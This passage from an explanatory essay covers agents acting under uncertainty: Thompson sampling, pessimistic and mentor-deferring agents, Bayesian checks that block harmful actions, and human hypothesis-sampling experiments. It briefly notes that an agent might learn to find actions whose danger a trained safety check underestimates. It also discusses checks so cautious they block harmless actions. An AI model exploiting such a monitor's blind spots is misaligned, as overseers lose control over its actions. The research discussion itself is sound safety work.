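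The paper also compares the sampling agent with one that uses the full posterior and plans ahead. Suppose there are 101 actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.99. Exactly one of the others gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent has no idea which one gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the full-posterior agent always takes action 1, because searching for an extra 0.01 would lose more reward than it could expect to gain. The sampling agent never takes action 1, because it isn't the best action under any hypothesis. If it draws a new hypothesis each round, it tries about fifty actions that give no reward before it finds the best one. Over the first hundred rounds, its total reward is about 50 less than if it had always taken the best action, compared with 1 less for the full-posterior agent.

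In this example, the sampling agent's later gains make up for its early losses after about 5,000 rounds, so someone who cares equally about all future rounds would prefer it from then on. But if each worthless action were a trap, the sampling agent would have a 99% chance of falling into one on its first move.

Leike and colleagues mention an odd way to close the gap, by adding the weighted average of all the environments as another hypothesis. If its prior is close to 1, the sampling agent will nearly always draw it and act like the full-posterior agent. A sampling agent's behavior therefore depends on how someone wrote the list of hypotheses, as with the merged readings of the shared drive.

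### Agents that have to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turn the remark about exploring traps into a theorem. It applies to any agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, and it assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or eventually become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the latter "incapacitated", because an agent acting freely in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

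To prove this, suppose the agent tries some dangerous action only ten times and then gives it up. Imagine an environment that matches the real one until the eleventh attempt, after which all rewards are maximal forever. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with this environment. Since the agent is guaranteed to become optimal there too, it can't have stopped at ten. The same reasoning applies to any other number, so the agent repeats the action without limit. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

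This argument has a small gap when applied to Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling among the agents that, with probability 1, become optimal on average over time, but Leike and colleagues proved a different kind of convergence and left open whether this one holds. The argument still seems to apply, at least when the dangerous action is always available and the agent's hypotheses include every computable environment.

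That last condition excludes an assistant choosing among three readings of "clear up", because the assistant has no hypothesis under which wiping the eleventh drive leads to paradise. The theorem also gives no estimate of how soon the disaster comes. I read it mainly as a reason not to make asymptotic optimality a design goal for agents that can do permanent damage.

A full-posterior agent that discounts the future can stop exploring, as in Rothschild's result about bandits. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out 50% sure that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and trying again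 is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given that the alternative is to keep exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

### Rare large losses without traps

Large losses can also build up when every mistake is reversible. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, look at bandit algorithms that achieve the lowest possible average regret in the long run. That average grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. But for many kinds of continuous reward, including normally distributed ones, they prove that

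P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large losses up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation concerns the power of x and leaves out slower-growing factors. Over a million rounds, then, the chance of losing more than 100,000 is something like one in 100,000. Average regret hardly registers this, because a loss of size T with probability 1/T adds only about 1 to the average.

These losses usually begin when the best option happens to do poorly in its first few trials, so the agent judges it inferior and rarely tries it again. An efficient algorithm tries an apparently inferior option only about log T times, so about log T unlucky results in a row are enough to sustain the mistake. The probability of such a run shrinks exponentially with its length, which means it falls only as a power of T. The opposite mistake, where a bad option looks good throughout, is far less likely because it requires a number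 of lucky results proportional to T.

Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules both have this weakness, so it isn't a reason to avoid random draws in particular. The weakness is milder when feedback is yes-or-no. Suppose readers find a news briefing useful 90% of the time in one format and 70% in the other. Fan and Glynn's formula for one upper-confidence rule then gives a probability that falls roughly as 1/x^1.9. The exponent gets closer to 1 as the two percentages get closer together.

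Large losses become much more likely, and average regret grows much faster, when the agent's model of the feedback is wrong. If rewards follow a normal distribution with twice the variance the agent assumes, the probability of a loss larger than x falls only as about 1/√x, and average regret grows at least roughly as the square root of T instead of its logarithm. This holds for both Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence rule. Feedback that comes in streaks, which a person's moods might cause, has a similar effect on upper-confidence rules even if the agent assumes the right overall spread of rewards.

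One remedy is to explore more than average regret alone would justify. Fan and Glynn show that doubling the exploration term in an upper-confidence rule makes the probability of a loss larger than x fall at least as fast as about 1/x², while roughly doubling average regret. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) derive the best possible tradeoff between average regret and the probability of large losses. If a designer knows the number of rounds T in advance and accepts average regret that grows as √T, the probability of a very large loss can shrink roughly as exp(−√T). They note that this probability must shrink more slowly for algorithms with near-logarithmic regret, including standard Thompson sampling.

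Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, show that these results largely do not depend on convenient textbook distributions. They prove a lower limit on the probability of large losses for any algorithm with optimal average regret, over very general classes of rewards. They also prove an upper limit for a generalised upper-confidence rule. When rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, the two limits match exactly. When rewards can fall anywhere in a bounded range, a gap remains. They leave the equivalent analysis of Thompson sampling to future work.

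Exploring more protects an agent against early bad luck if it can always go back to an option it dropped. But if one of the options is a trap, the agent should explore less, because every extra trial is another chance to fall in. A designer has to know which situation the agent is in before choosing how much it should explore, and neither kind of theorem can show which one it is.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

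*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that is cautious about anything new. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then applies the worst-case rule to those models alone.

In the shared-drive example, with readings at 60%, 30% and 10%, an agent with β = 0.95 has to keep all three, so it archives the files. If the legal-records reading falls to 1%, the same agent drops it and deletes the files. The agent would need a β of at least 0.99 to keep that reading.

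The main theorem covers any event that has never happened before, provided that the agent's models are rich enough to describe it. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The number c is the prior probability of a "doomed" version of the true model, relative to w. The doomed version is identical to the truth until the event happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards.

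The proof reverses the imaginary heaven argument by using a model that matches the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward afterwards. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the false model's probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the false model among those it considers, which makes the worst-case value of causing the event zero. The agent therefore avoids causing it, even if nobody has told it which events are bad or could describe them.

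That generality also requires a β very close to 1. If the true model has a prior of 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which a trusted mentor chooses the actions, so that the true model's probability rises before the agent takes over. The theorem also doesn't distinguish harmful novelties from useful ones.

To keep the agent from being paralysed, Cohen and Hutter let it defer to the mentor throughout its life. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. The agent uses Thompson sampling only to decide when to defer, not to choose its own actions. This seems a much safer use of random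 sampling, since an unlucky draw only wastes the mentor's time or delays a useful lesson.

They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. With β close enough to 1, the agent will almost certainly never take an action that the mentor would never take.

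The guarantee holds only if the mentor doesn't cause the catastrophe either. The agent must also see its rewards and have the true model among its hypotheses. In general, nobody can compute what the agent should do. Cohen and Hutter also mention experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism, always planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

### Putting a limit on the chance of harm

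A designer can instead let the agent choose actions by any method and use a separate check to block the dangerous ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how such a check could bound the true probability of harm when one of the theories being considered is right but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can understate the risk if the correct theory is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is always safe, but then a single implausible theory is enough to block an action. Their solution is to take the highest estimate among the theories that are plausible enough.

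If the data are independent samples from a fixed process, the check multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but nobody knows when there is enough data.

An agent's actions change what it sees, so its data are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is never below the true probability of harm.

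In the shared-drive example, the legal-records reading had the lowest prior, 0.2, so 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. At its current probability of 10%, the legal-records reading easily counts as plausible. Under that reading, deleting is certain to destroy legal records, so the check blocks deletion. A check that used the posterior average would put the risk at 10% and allow deletion under any risk limit above 10%.

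This check would stop a sampling agent from ignoring a plausible warning or following a rare but disastrous recommendation. It also avoids comparing scores across hypotheses, because it uses only probabilities of harm. But someone still has to define harm, and the true theory must have a prior probability above zero.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on an "exploding bandit" with ten actions and up to 25 steps. The bandit exploded, ending the episode, whenever a reward exceeded a certain level, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes with each check. With a very small α, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a check based on the posterior average, and sometimes worse on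 both safety and reward.

Plain averaging did fairly well, though the test favoured it. The agent's prior matched the way the experimenters generated the problems, so its average was as trustworthy as it could be. The bound is meant for cases where the prior gives the truth too little weight.

Even a check that used the true probability of harm allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues note that taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of disaster. To keep the total risk over 25 actions at 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.04% per action.

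They also list excess caution as an unsolved problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and nobody has bounded how much such theories would restrict the agent. As a remedy, they suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Another open problem is that a real check would be a trained network, and an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

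### When doing nothing is also harmful

All these rules work best when there is a safe option to fall back on, such as archiving in the shared-drive example. Suppose instead there is a 0.1% chance that the files contain personal data that the organisation must erase today, in which case archiving scores −300 and deleting scores 10. The worst result of archiving is now −300, while the worst result of deleting is still −200. A rule that considers the worst case under every reading therefore switches to deleting, despite the 10% chance of destroying legal records. The full-posterior agent still archives, because the expected value of archiving is about 6.8, compared with −20 for deleting.

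A designer could fix this case by ignoring readings with probabilities as low as 0.1%, but would then also ignore equally unlikely warnings about deletion. At such small probabilities, a worst-case rule's behavior depends on which disasters someone thought to include.

A check on harmful actions has a similar flaw if it doesn't cover doing nothing. In the exploding bandit, rejecting every action simply ended the episode, and the only loss was the forgone reward. But an assistant that does nothing while a deadline passes may cause the kind of harm the check was meant to prevent. If the check does cover inaction, every option may exceed the limit, and the check then gives no way to choose among them. Asking a mentor resolves this only if the mentor answers in time.

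## Experiments on how people sample hypotheses

People also have to act without knowing which of several explanations is right. In many experiments, the distribution of answers across a group matches a Bayesian posterior, while each person seems to rely on only one or two hypotheses drawn from it. Some psychologists argue that this is a sensible use of limited time. Whether their argument supports sampling for machines too depends on why sampling works for people and where it fails.

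### One rule for each learner

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which people studied examples of two categories, A and B, and then classified new items. A Bayesian model that averaged over all the possible rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities, predicted almost perfectly what share of people would put each item in A, but it predicted individuals' answers poorly. A 2008 reanalysis of more than a hundred of these learners looked at each person's answers to seven test items together and found that they fitted one rule or a few. Different people used different rules, and the share using each rule roughly matched its posterior probability.

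The pattern of people's answers can show whether they each follow one rule or weigh both rules and guess. Suppose a shape rule and a colour rule are equally likely. The shape rule puts one item in A and another in B, and the colour rule does the reverse. Half the group will put each item in A whichever method people use. But people who follow one rule will never put both items in A, whereas people who weigh both and guess separately about each item will do so a quarter of the time.

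Predictions about everyday quantities show a similar pattern. In a 2006 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, people estimated quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the length of a poem, the running time of a film and the length of a pharaoh's reign. The median guess was close to the median of the correct posterior, but the guesses were spread out about as widely as the posterior itself. If everyone had worked out the best answer, the guesses should have clustered around the median. There were some exceptions, such as guesses about human life spans, which varied less than the posterior.

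### What one sample costs

Suppose someone has to choose between two answers and their posterior gives the first a probability of p. Always choosing the likelier answer is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Someone who draws one sample and goes with it picks the first answer with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so their accuracy is

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.7, one sample is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the full posterior. The two methods do equally well at p = 0.5, where no method beats guessing, and at p = 1, where one sample is always right. If all values of p are equally likely, one sample is right two-thirds of the time on average and the full posterior three-quarters of the time. A coin toss is right half the time, so one sample achieves two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

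Further samples add less. Someone who draws an odd number k of samples and follows the majority has an average accuracy of

3/4 − 1 / (4(k + 2))

which is 70% for three samples and about 71% for five.

Vul and colleagues then ask how many samples are worth the time. Suppose acting takes r times as long as drawing a sample, and another decision is always waiting. A decision with k samples then takes r + k units of time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the average payoff is 1/3 with one sample and 0.4 with three. One sample therefore earns more per unit of time if

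(1/3) / (r + 1) > 0.4 / (r + 3)

which is true when r is below 9. Vul and colleagues give a similar threshold of 10. If mistakes cost nothing, the same calculation favours guessing without any thought when r is below 3, though they put that threshold at 2. One sample is then better than three until r reaches 39.

They speculate that r is around 10 in typical experiments, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds. More flexible methods, such as stopping once one answer is far enough ahead, lead to nearly the same number of samples. With up to 32 possible answers, one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times, although the best number rises faster as each sample takes less time.

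This argument assumes that people have other decisions to make, because someone with a single decision and plenty of time gains nothing by deciding quickly. It also assumes that each sample comes from the correct posterior. Vul and colleagues point out that producing such a sample may take a lot of calculation.

### Do people sample more when more is at stake?

If people sample to save time, they should think harder when a mistake would be worse. Vul and colleagues looked for this in experiments on probability matching, where people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will happen. If one outcome happens 70% of the time, many people predict it about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they predicted it every time. Someone who based each prediction on a single sample would do the same.

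Their analysis covers 25 studies from a review published in 2000. For each one, they worked out how much a person would gain per prediction by always choosing the likelier outcome. If that outcome has probability p and a right answer pays D cents more than a wrong one, the gain is

(2p − 1) · (1 − p) · D

With p = 0.7 and D = 10, it comes to 1.2 cents. They also estimated how many samples would explain the participants' choices. In the same example, someone who picks the more likely outcome about 84% of the time behaves as if drawing samples until one outcome leads by two, which takes about 3.4 samples on average.

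Studies with higher stakes tended to have higher estimated numbers of samples (correlation 0.61 on logarithmic scales, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). People seem to come closer to the best strategy when the stakes are higher, but I don't think this shows that they draw more samples. The usual model of error-prone choice, which involves no sampling, also predicts fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger. The stakes and the estimated number of samples also both depend on p, which could account for some of the correlation.

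### Rare disasters and weighted samples

Vul and colleagues use Russian roulette to show where small samples fail. One chamber in six holds a bullet, so a person who imagines a single outcome will usually imagine surviving and pull the trigger.

Their model can be used to work out how extra samples would affect the assistant with the shared drive. It draws k hypotheses, adds up each action's scores under them, and takes the action with the highest total. With one draw it is the sampling agent, and as k grows it approaches the full-posterior agent. In the original example, the three readings of "clear up" had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Deleting the files beat archiving them by 4 points under the first reading but lost by 30 and 205 points under the second and third. With three or five draws, the assistant deletes the files only if every draw is the first reading.

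| Readings drawn | Chance of deleting | Expected value | Chance of destroying legal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −9.16 | 6% |
| 3 | 22% | 1.25 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 8% | 4.99 | 0.8% |
| Full posterior | 0% | 7.1 | 0% |

A few draws therefore remove most of the loss, because the damaging readings are fairly likely. Finding a rare but disastrous reading would take many more. If the legal-records reading had a probability of 1%, the assistant would need 69 draws for a 50% chance of considering it.

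*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) makes the same calculation for people. Someone who samples outcomes according to their probability would need 51 samples to refuse Russian roulette at least 99.99% of the time. They would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of thinking of a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal accident on a motorcycle ride without a helmet.

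Their remedy is to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen. In a choice between two actions, a person should imagine each possible situation with a probability proportional to

(its actual probability) × (how much the choice matters in it)

and then give the more extreme situations less weight when adding up the results, to correct for having imagined them so often. With death scored at minus a billion and the thrill of playing at 1, a single sample is then enough to refuse Russian roulette more than 99.99% of the time.

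On the original shared drive, the weights for the three readings are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, 0.3 × 30 = 9 and 0.1 × 205 = 20.5. The assistant would draw the legal-records reading 64% of the time and the harmless one, which leads it to delete the files, only 7.5% of the time. Its expected value would be about 5.1, slightly better than with five ordinary draws.

An assistant that can already list three readings with their probabilities and scores doesn't need this method, because it could calculate the average directly. The method saves effort only if extreme possibilities come to mind without a full search. Lieder and colleagues suggest that they do in people because human memory stores extreme experiences more strongly. The weighting applies to gains as well as losses, so it isn't a cautious rule. Unlike ordinary sampling, it also requires scores on a common scale.

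Oversampling extreme events should also distort people's beliefs about how common those events are. Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online, excluding 22 who failed attention checks, and asked them how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015. Across 37 events, the more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Their estimates averaged about 160 times the true figure for murder, but only about half the true figure for moving home.

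Murder is also rare and gets a lot of news coverage, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of extremeness. Lieder and colleagues cite better evidence from earlier experiments, in which people overestimated how often extreme outcomes had occurred compared with equally frequent moderate ones.

### Children's guesses

In *Rational variability in children's causal inferences* (Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2012), four- and five-year-olds watched an experimenter count coloured blocks into a bag and then knock the bag over, apparently by accident. A toy machine lit up as if a block had fallen into it, and the children had to say what colour the block was. The experimenter never told them whether they were right, so they couldn't have learned their answers from rewards.

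The more common a colour was, the more often they guessed it.

| Share of blocks in the commonest colour | Number of colours | Children | Share who guessed that colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 25 | 84% |
| 82% | 3 | 50 | 72% |
| 80% | 2 | 40 | 70% |
| 75% | 2 | 25 | 60% |
| 64% | 3 | 50 | 48% |

A child who always tried to name the most likely colour would choose the most common one in every row. Distraction or confusion could lower the figures, but a constant rate of mistakes wouldn't make them fall steadily as the colours became more balanced. Denison and colleagues compared this explanation with one in which most children drew a sample and the rest guessed at random. The two-colour results were about four times as probable under the sampling model, and the three-colour results about seven times as probable, which are modest differences. Denison and colleagues acknowledge that children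 who always aimed for the most likely colour might produce the same pattern if they remembered the counts less reliably when the numbers were closer.

The children weren't just naming colours in proportion to how many blocks they had seen. In another experiment, one bag held 14 red and 6 blue blocks and another held 2 blue blocks. The experimenter shuffled the bags, picked one apparently at random and tipped it over. Only 36% of all the blocks were blue, but the chance that a blue one had fallen out was

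½ × 6/20 + ½ × 1 = 65%

The children guessed blue 68% of the time. When the experimenter poured all the blocks into one bag, the children guessed red 67% of the time, close to red's 64% share of the blocks. So their guesses followed the probability of each explanation, even when that probability conflicted with the raw counts.

### Fresh samples, reused samples and biased beliefs

Answers could vary from person to person even if nobody is sampling, because each person might have slightly different beliefs and give their own best answer every time. For instance, someone who has baked only three cakes will predict a baking time from those three, and the predictions of a group of such people could reproduce the full range of baking times. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei raised this possibility in 2008.

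Asking the same person more than once helps distinguish these explanations. Vul and colleagues asked people several times to estimate the prices of products such as diamond rings. Each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, while people's average guesses varied from person to person about as much as real prices. People with fixed but mistaken beliefs would produce this pattern, but so would people who drew a few remembered prices and reused them.

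Three other results make it more likely that people reuse samples, because a fixed personal bias wouldn't predict any of them. When people answer a question a second time, their two guesses are less alike if more time has passed between them, which suggests that they forget the earlier sample. Guesses made close together are less alike in people with poorer working memory. In visual tasks designed so that people couldn't reuse a sample, their guesses appeared to be independent.

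Denison and colleagues also found that the delay between guesses affected children's answers. They asked some children to guess three times in one session, with 80% of the blocks red each time. Sixteen of the 20 switched colours after every guess. Children may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. When the guesses were a week apart, half of the children said red all three times, close to the 51% that independent samples would produce. But two of the 20 said blue every time, which independent sampling would produce in less than 1% of children.

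People's choices may also vary because of noise that arises before they consider any hypotheses. Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020), in *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, studied people judging which of two displays contained more items. They explain people's mistakes with a model in which the brain represents each quantity by a limited number of noisy yes-or-no signals. Under this model, someone who always chooses the display that seems to have more items can still answer differently from one trial to the next. Variable choices alone therefore can't show that a person is choosing at random among hypotheses.

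Vul and colleagues limit their claim to questions where people choose an answer they think is true. When people rate how likely something is, they seem to combine many possibilities. People's movements and basic perceptual judgements also often come much closer to the Bayesian ideal than a few samples would allow.

### Keeping a hypothesis until the evidence counts against it

*Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) proposes that learners keep one hypothesis until they see evidence against it, then draw another from the updated posterior.

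Across a group, this procedure still produces hypotheses in proportion to the posterior, so early hypotheses don't get too much influence. Suppose a hundred assistants each draw a reading of "clear up", so that about 60 act on reading 1, 30 on reading 2 and 10 on reading 3. A message then reveals that the user still needs something on the drive. This message rules out reading 1 and is equally likely under the other two. The 40 assistants acting on readings 2 and 3 keep them. The other 60 draw again from the new posterior, which is 75% for reading 2 and 25% for reading 3. That makes about 30 + 45 = 75 assistants on reading 2 and 10 + 15 = 25 on reading 3, which matches the new posterior.

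In general, if the evidence is consistent with hypotheses whose combined probability was C, the share of learners holding a surviving hypothesis h becomes

P(h) + (1 − C) · P(h)/C = P(h)/C

which is the posterior probability of h. With less decisive evidence, the result still holds if each learner keeps their hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood of the new evidence under it, and otherwise draws again.

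Bonawitz and colleagues tested the proposed strategy on adults and preschoolers by asking for a new prediction after each piece of evidence. One task had 16 possible explanations for which blocks made other blocks light up. In another, red, green and blue blocks activated a machine on five, three and one out of six attempts respectively, and people had to identify a block that had lost its colour. The behaviour of both adults and children was consistent with the strategy, which predicts that people will tend to keep the hypothesis they already hold, whereas someone who drew a fresh hypothesis every time would not favour their previous answer.

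The strategy also determines how long a sampling agent keeps a hypothesis. An assistant that has started sorting a drive by client would continue until the user gave it a reason to reconsider, instead of switching when a timer ran out. This would stop the nightly reorganisations described earlier. It wouldn't make the first draw any safer, because an assistant that starts by deleting files may get no relevant evidence until after they are gone.

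### How people explore

In bandit experiments, unlike the experiments described so far, an answer can help improve later ones. This is closer to the setting where Thompson sampling has its regret guarantees.

Samuel Gershman developed a two-armed bandit task that distinguishes Thompson sampling from upper-confidence-bound rules, which add a bonus for uncertain options. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) used it with 31 people in a brain scanner in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*. Each option was labelled either "safe", meaning it always paid the same amount within a block of trials, or "risky", meaning it paid varying amounts around a fixed average.

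An uncertainty bonus should make people favour a risky option over a safe one when they expect both to pay the same. Thompson sampling wouldn't produce this preference. Instead, it makes choices more random when both options are uncertain. To see why, suppose a person's beliefs about the two options' average rewards follow normal distributions whose means differ by V, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The difference between one draw from each has a mean of V and a standard deviation of

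TU = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

so the person picks the first option with probability Φ(V/TU), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If V is 2 points and both standard deviations are 1, they pick the better-looking option 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 4, they pick it only 64% of the time.

Tomov and colleagues combined the two effects in one formula:

P(choose option 1) = Φ(w₁ · V + w₂ · (σ₁ − σ₂) + w₃ · V/TU)

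Here w₂ measures the pull towards uncertain options and w₃ measures the kind of randomness that Thompson sampling predicts. Both were reliably above zero, and the combined formula predicted choices better than a formula with only one of the effects. These results agree with Gershman's earlier studies. In simulations, the combined rule also earned more than either part alone.

The evidence for the bonus was stronger in this sample. People clearly favoured risky options over equally good safe ones. Their choices were also more random when both options were risky, but the difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.07). Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and note that the earlier experiments found the same pattern.

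The scans linked the difference in uncertainty between the options to activity in one part of the right prefrontal cortex, and total uncertainty to activity in another part. Activity in the first region predicted when people would favour uncertain options, and activity in the second predicted when their choices would be more random. The analysis focused on locations from a previous study because the link between the first region and uncertainty wasn't significant after correction in a whole-brain search. A decision signal in the motor cortex also varied more when total uncertainty was higher, as it would if people were sampling hypotheses. But the brain could produce the same choices by adding noise in proportion to uncertainty, without drawing a hypothesis and acting as if it were true.

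### Simpler ways to explore

*Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people also explore in cruder ways. Sixty people chose which of three trees to pick apples from, with larger apples counting as better rewards. They could see up to three earlier apples from each tree, but some trees had none to show and some had a single poor one. Each round allowed either one pick or six.

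Thompson sampling rarely chooses a tree that looks poor. Someone who occasionally picks at random, regardless of what they know, will choose it more often and be less consistent when the same choice comes up again. People did choose the poor tree more often when they had six picks than when they had one. The model that best predicted their choices combined Thompson sampling with some purely random picks and a bonus for trees they knew nothing about. It predicted 55% of the choices the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 33% for chance.

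Dubois and colleagues argue that the random picks weren't just lapses of attention, because people made more of them when exploration was useful and took about as long over them as over other picks. A double-blind drug trial within the experiment gave further evidence. Participants received propranolol, which blocks some effects of noradrenaline, amisulpride, which blocks some effects of dopamine, or a placebo. People on propranolol chose the poor tree less often and were more consistent. Amisulpride had no such effect.

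The experiment provides less evidence about whether Thompson sampling itself is the right description. The second-best model replaced it with an uncertainty bonus, and the third-best used both. All three top models included the random picks and the novelty bonus. Before Dubois and colleagues added these simpler strategies, a mixture of Thompson sampling and an uncertainty bonus had fitted better than either alone, as in Gershman's studies.

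On their first pick, people were also more willing to accept a lower expected reward in exchange for information if they had five more picks left. Thompson sampling doesn't explain this because it ignores how many choices remain. The best-fitting model could reproduce the change only because Dubois and colleagues let the amount of random choice and the novelty bonus differ between the two conditions. In this respect, people behaved more like a full-posterior agent that plans ahead.

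Younger people seem to depend more on the cruder strategies. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, Dubois, Bowler and colleagues (2022) gave the apple task to 97 people in three groups, with average ages of about 9, 13 and 17. The younger groups made more random picks that ignored what they knew. This fits the idea that random choice is a low-effort substitute for careful thought, since working memory and planning are still developing at these ages.

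People also don't always seek out what they know least about. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants chose which of four card tables to learn about before a test of their knowledge. Each table had two decks with different proportions of blue and orange cards. People sometimes avoided the more uncertain option, even though the purpose of this stage was to learn. A fixed bonus for uncertainty can't explain this avoidance.

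### What carries over to AI agents

Most of these experiments concern beliefs about facts, such as the colour of a block or the average reward from a tree. The experimenter has already decided what counts as a good outcome, and a participant who makes a mistake loses a few points or cents. When every right answer earns the same amount and every wrong answer loses the same amount, a sampling agent loses little by ignoring the size of the gains and losses. Hypotheses about values can differ enormously in how much harm a mistake would do, as the three readings of "clear up" do, and these experiments provide almost no evidence about how well sampling handles such differences.

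The main argument for sampling in people is also that it saves time and effort. An assistant that has already scored two actions under three readings can average the scores almost instantly, so picking one reading at random saves almost no time. If a language model has to generate and score each reading, considering more of them does take time and money. But a few extra seconds are worthwhile when acting on a single reading might destroy legal records. Sampling one reading makes more sense when an agent makes thousands of minor, reversible choices.

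Limits on computation don't always justify acting on a random hypothesis, either. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, suggest that an agent without the time to find the best action should aim for one that is easier to identify. Their agent chooses a target χ, which is a rule linking each possible environment to an action worth learning about, so as to maximise

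(expected reward from χ) − λ · (information about the environment needed to learn χ)

When λ is close to zero, the agent looks for the best action. As λ rises, it settles for an action that takes less information to find. The algorithm still explores using a form of Thompson sampling, but the limit on what the agent can learn affects both which goal it pursues and how it chooses an action.

The experiments may be more useful for interpreting what people tell an agent. Suppose a user is 70% sure that folder A is the outdated copy and 30% sure that it is folder B, and feels strongly that only the outdated copy should be deleted. If the user answers from a single sample each time they are asked, they will name A 70% of the time and B the rest. An agent using the usual model of error-prone choice would infer from this inconsistency that the user hardly cares which folder it deletes. An agent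 that allowed for sampling could recognise that the user cares a great deal but is unsure which one is outdated.

Repeating a question also provides less evidence than an agent might assume. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a user needs a file, and thinks the user is three times as likely to answer "keep it" if they need it than if they don't. One such answer raises the probability to 75%, and two independent ones would raise it to 90%. But if the user's second answer reuses the thought behind the first, the probability should stay at 75%. Waiting a week before asking again, or asking about the file in a different way, would give the agent a better chance of learning something new.

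## Experiments with assistive robots and simulated helpers

An assistive machine has to work out what someone wants while it is already helping them. Its hypotheses are about a person's goals, so experiments on such machines are closer to the shared-drive problem than experiments on guessing the colour of a block. Most of them compare an agent that uses the full posterior or follows a cautious rule with one that acts on a single predicted goal or takes its instructions literally. Hardly any include an agent that acts on a sampled hypothesis, so estimating how one might have done takes some extra calculation.

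### Moving towards several goals at once

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had people use two joysticks to steer a robot arm and pick up a canteen, a block or a cup. The robot assigns a probability to each object being the one the user wants, and updates it from the user's joystick movements. Like Ortega and Braun's agent, it doesn't count its own movements as evidence.

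For each possible movement a, the robot estimates the expected remaining cost

Q(a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(a)

with the sum running over the objects g. Q_g(a) is the cost of making that movement and then continuing to object g in the best way, plus a penalty for departing from the user's command. The robot moves in whatever direction lowers Q. If all three objects are ahead, it moves forward before it knows which one the user wants. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, the two pulls cancel and the user's command decides.

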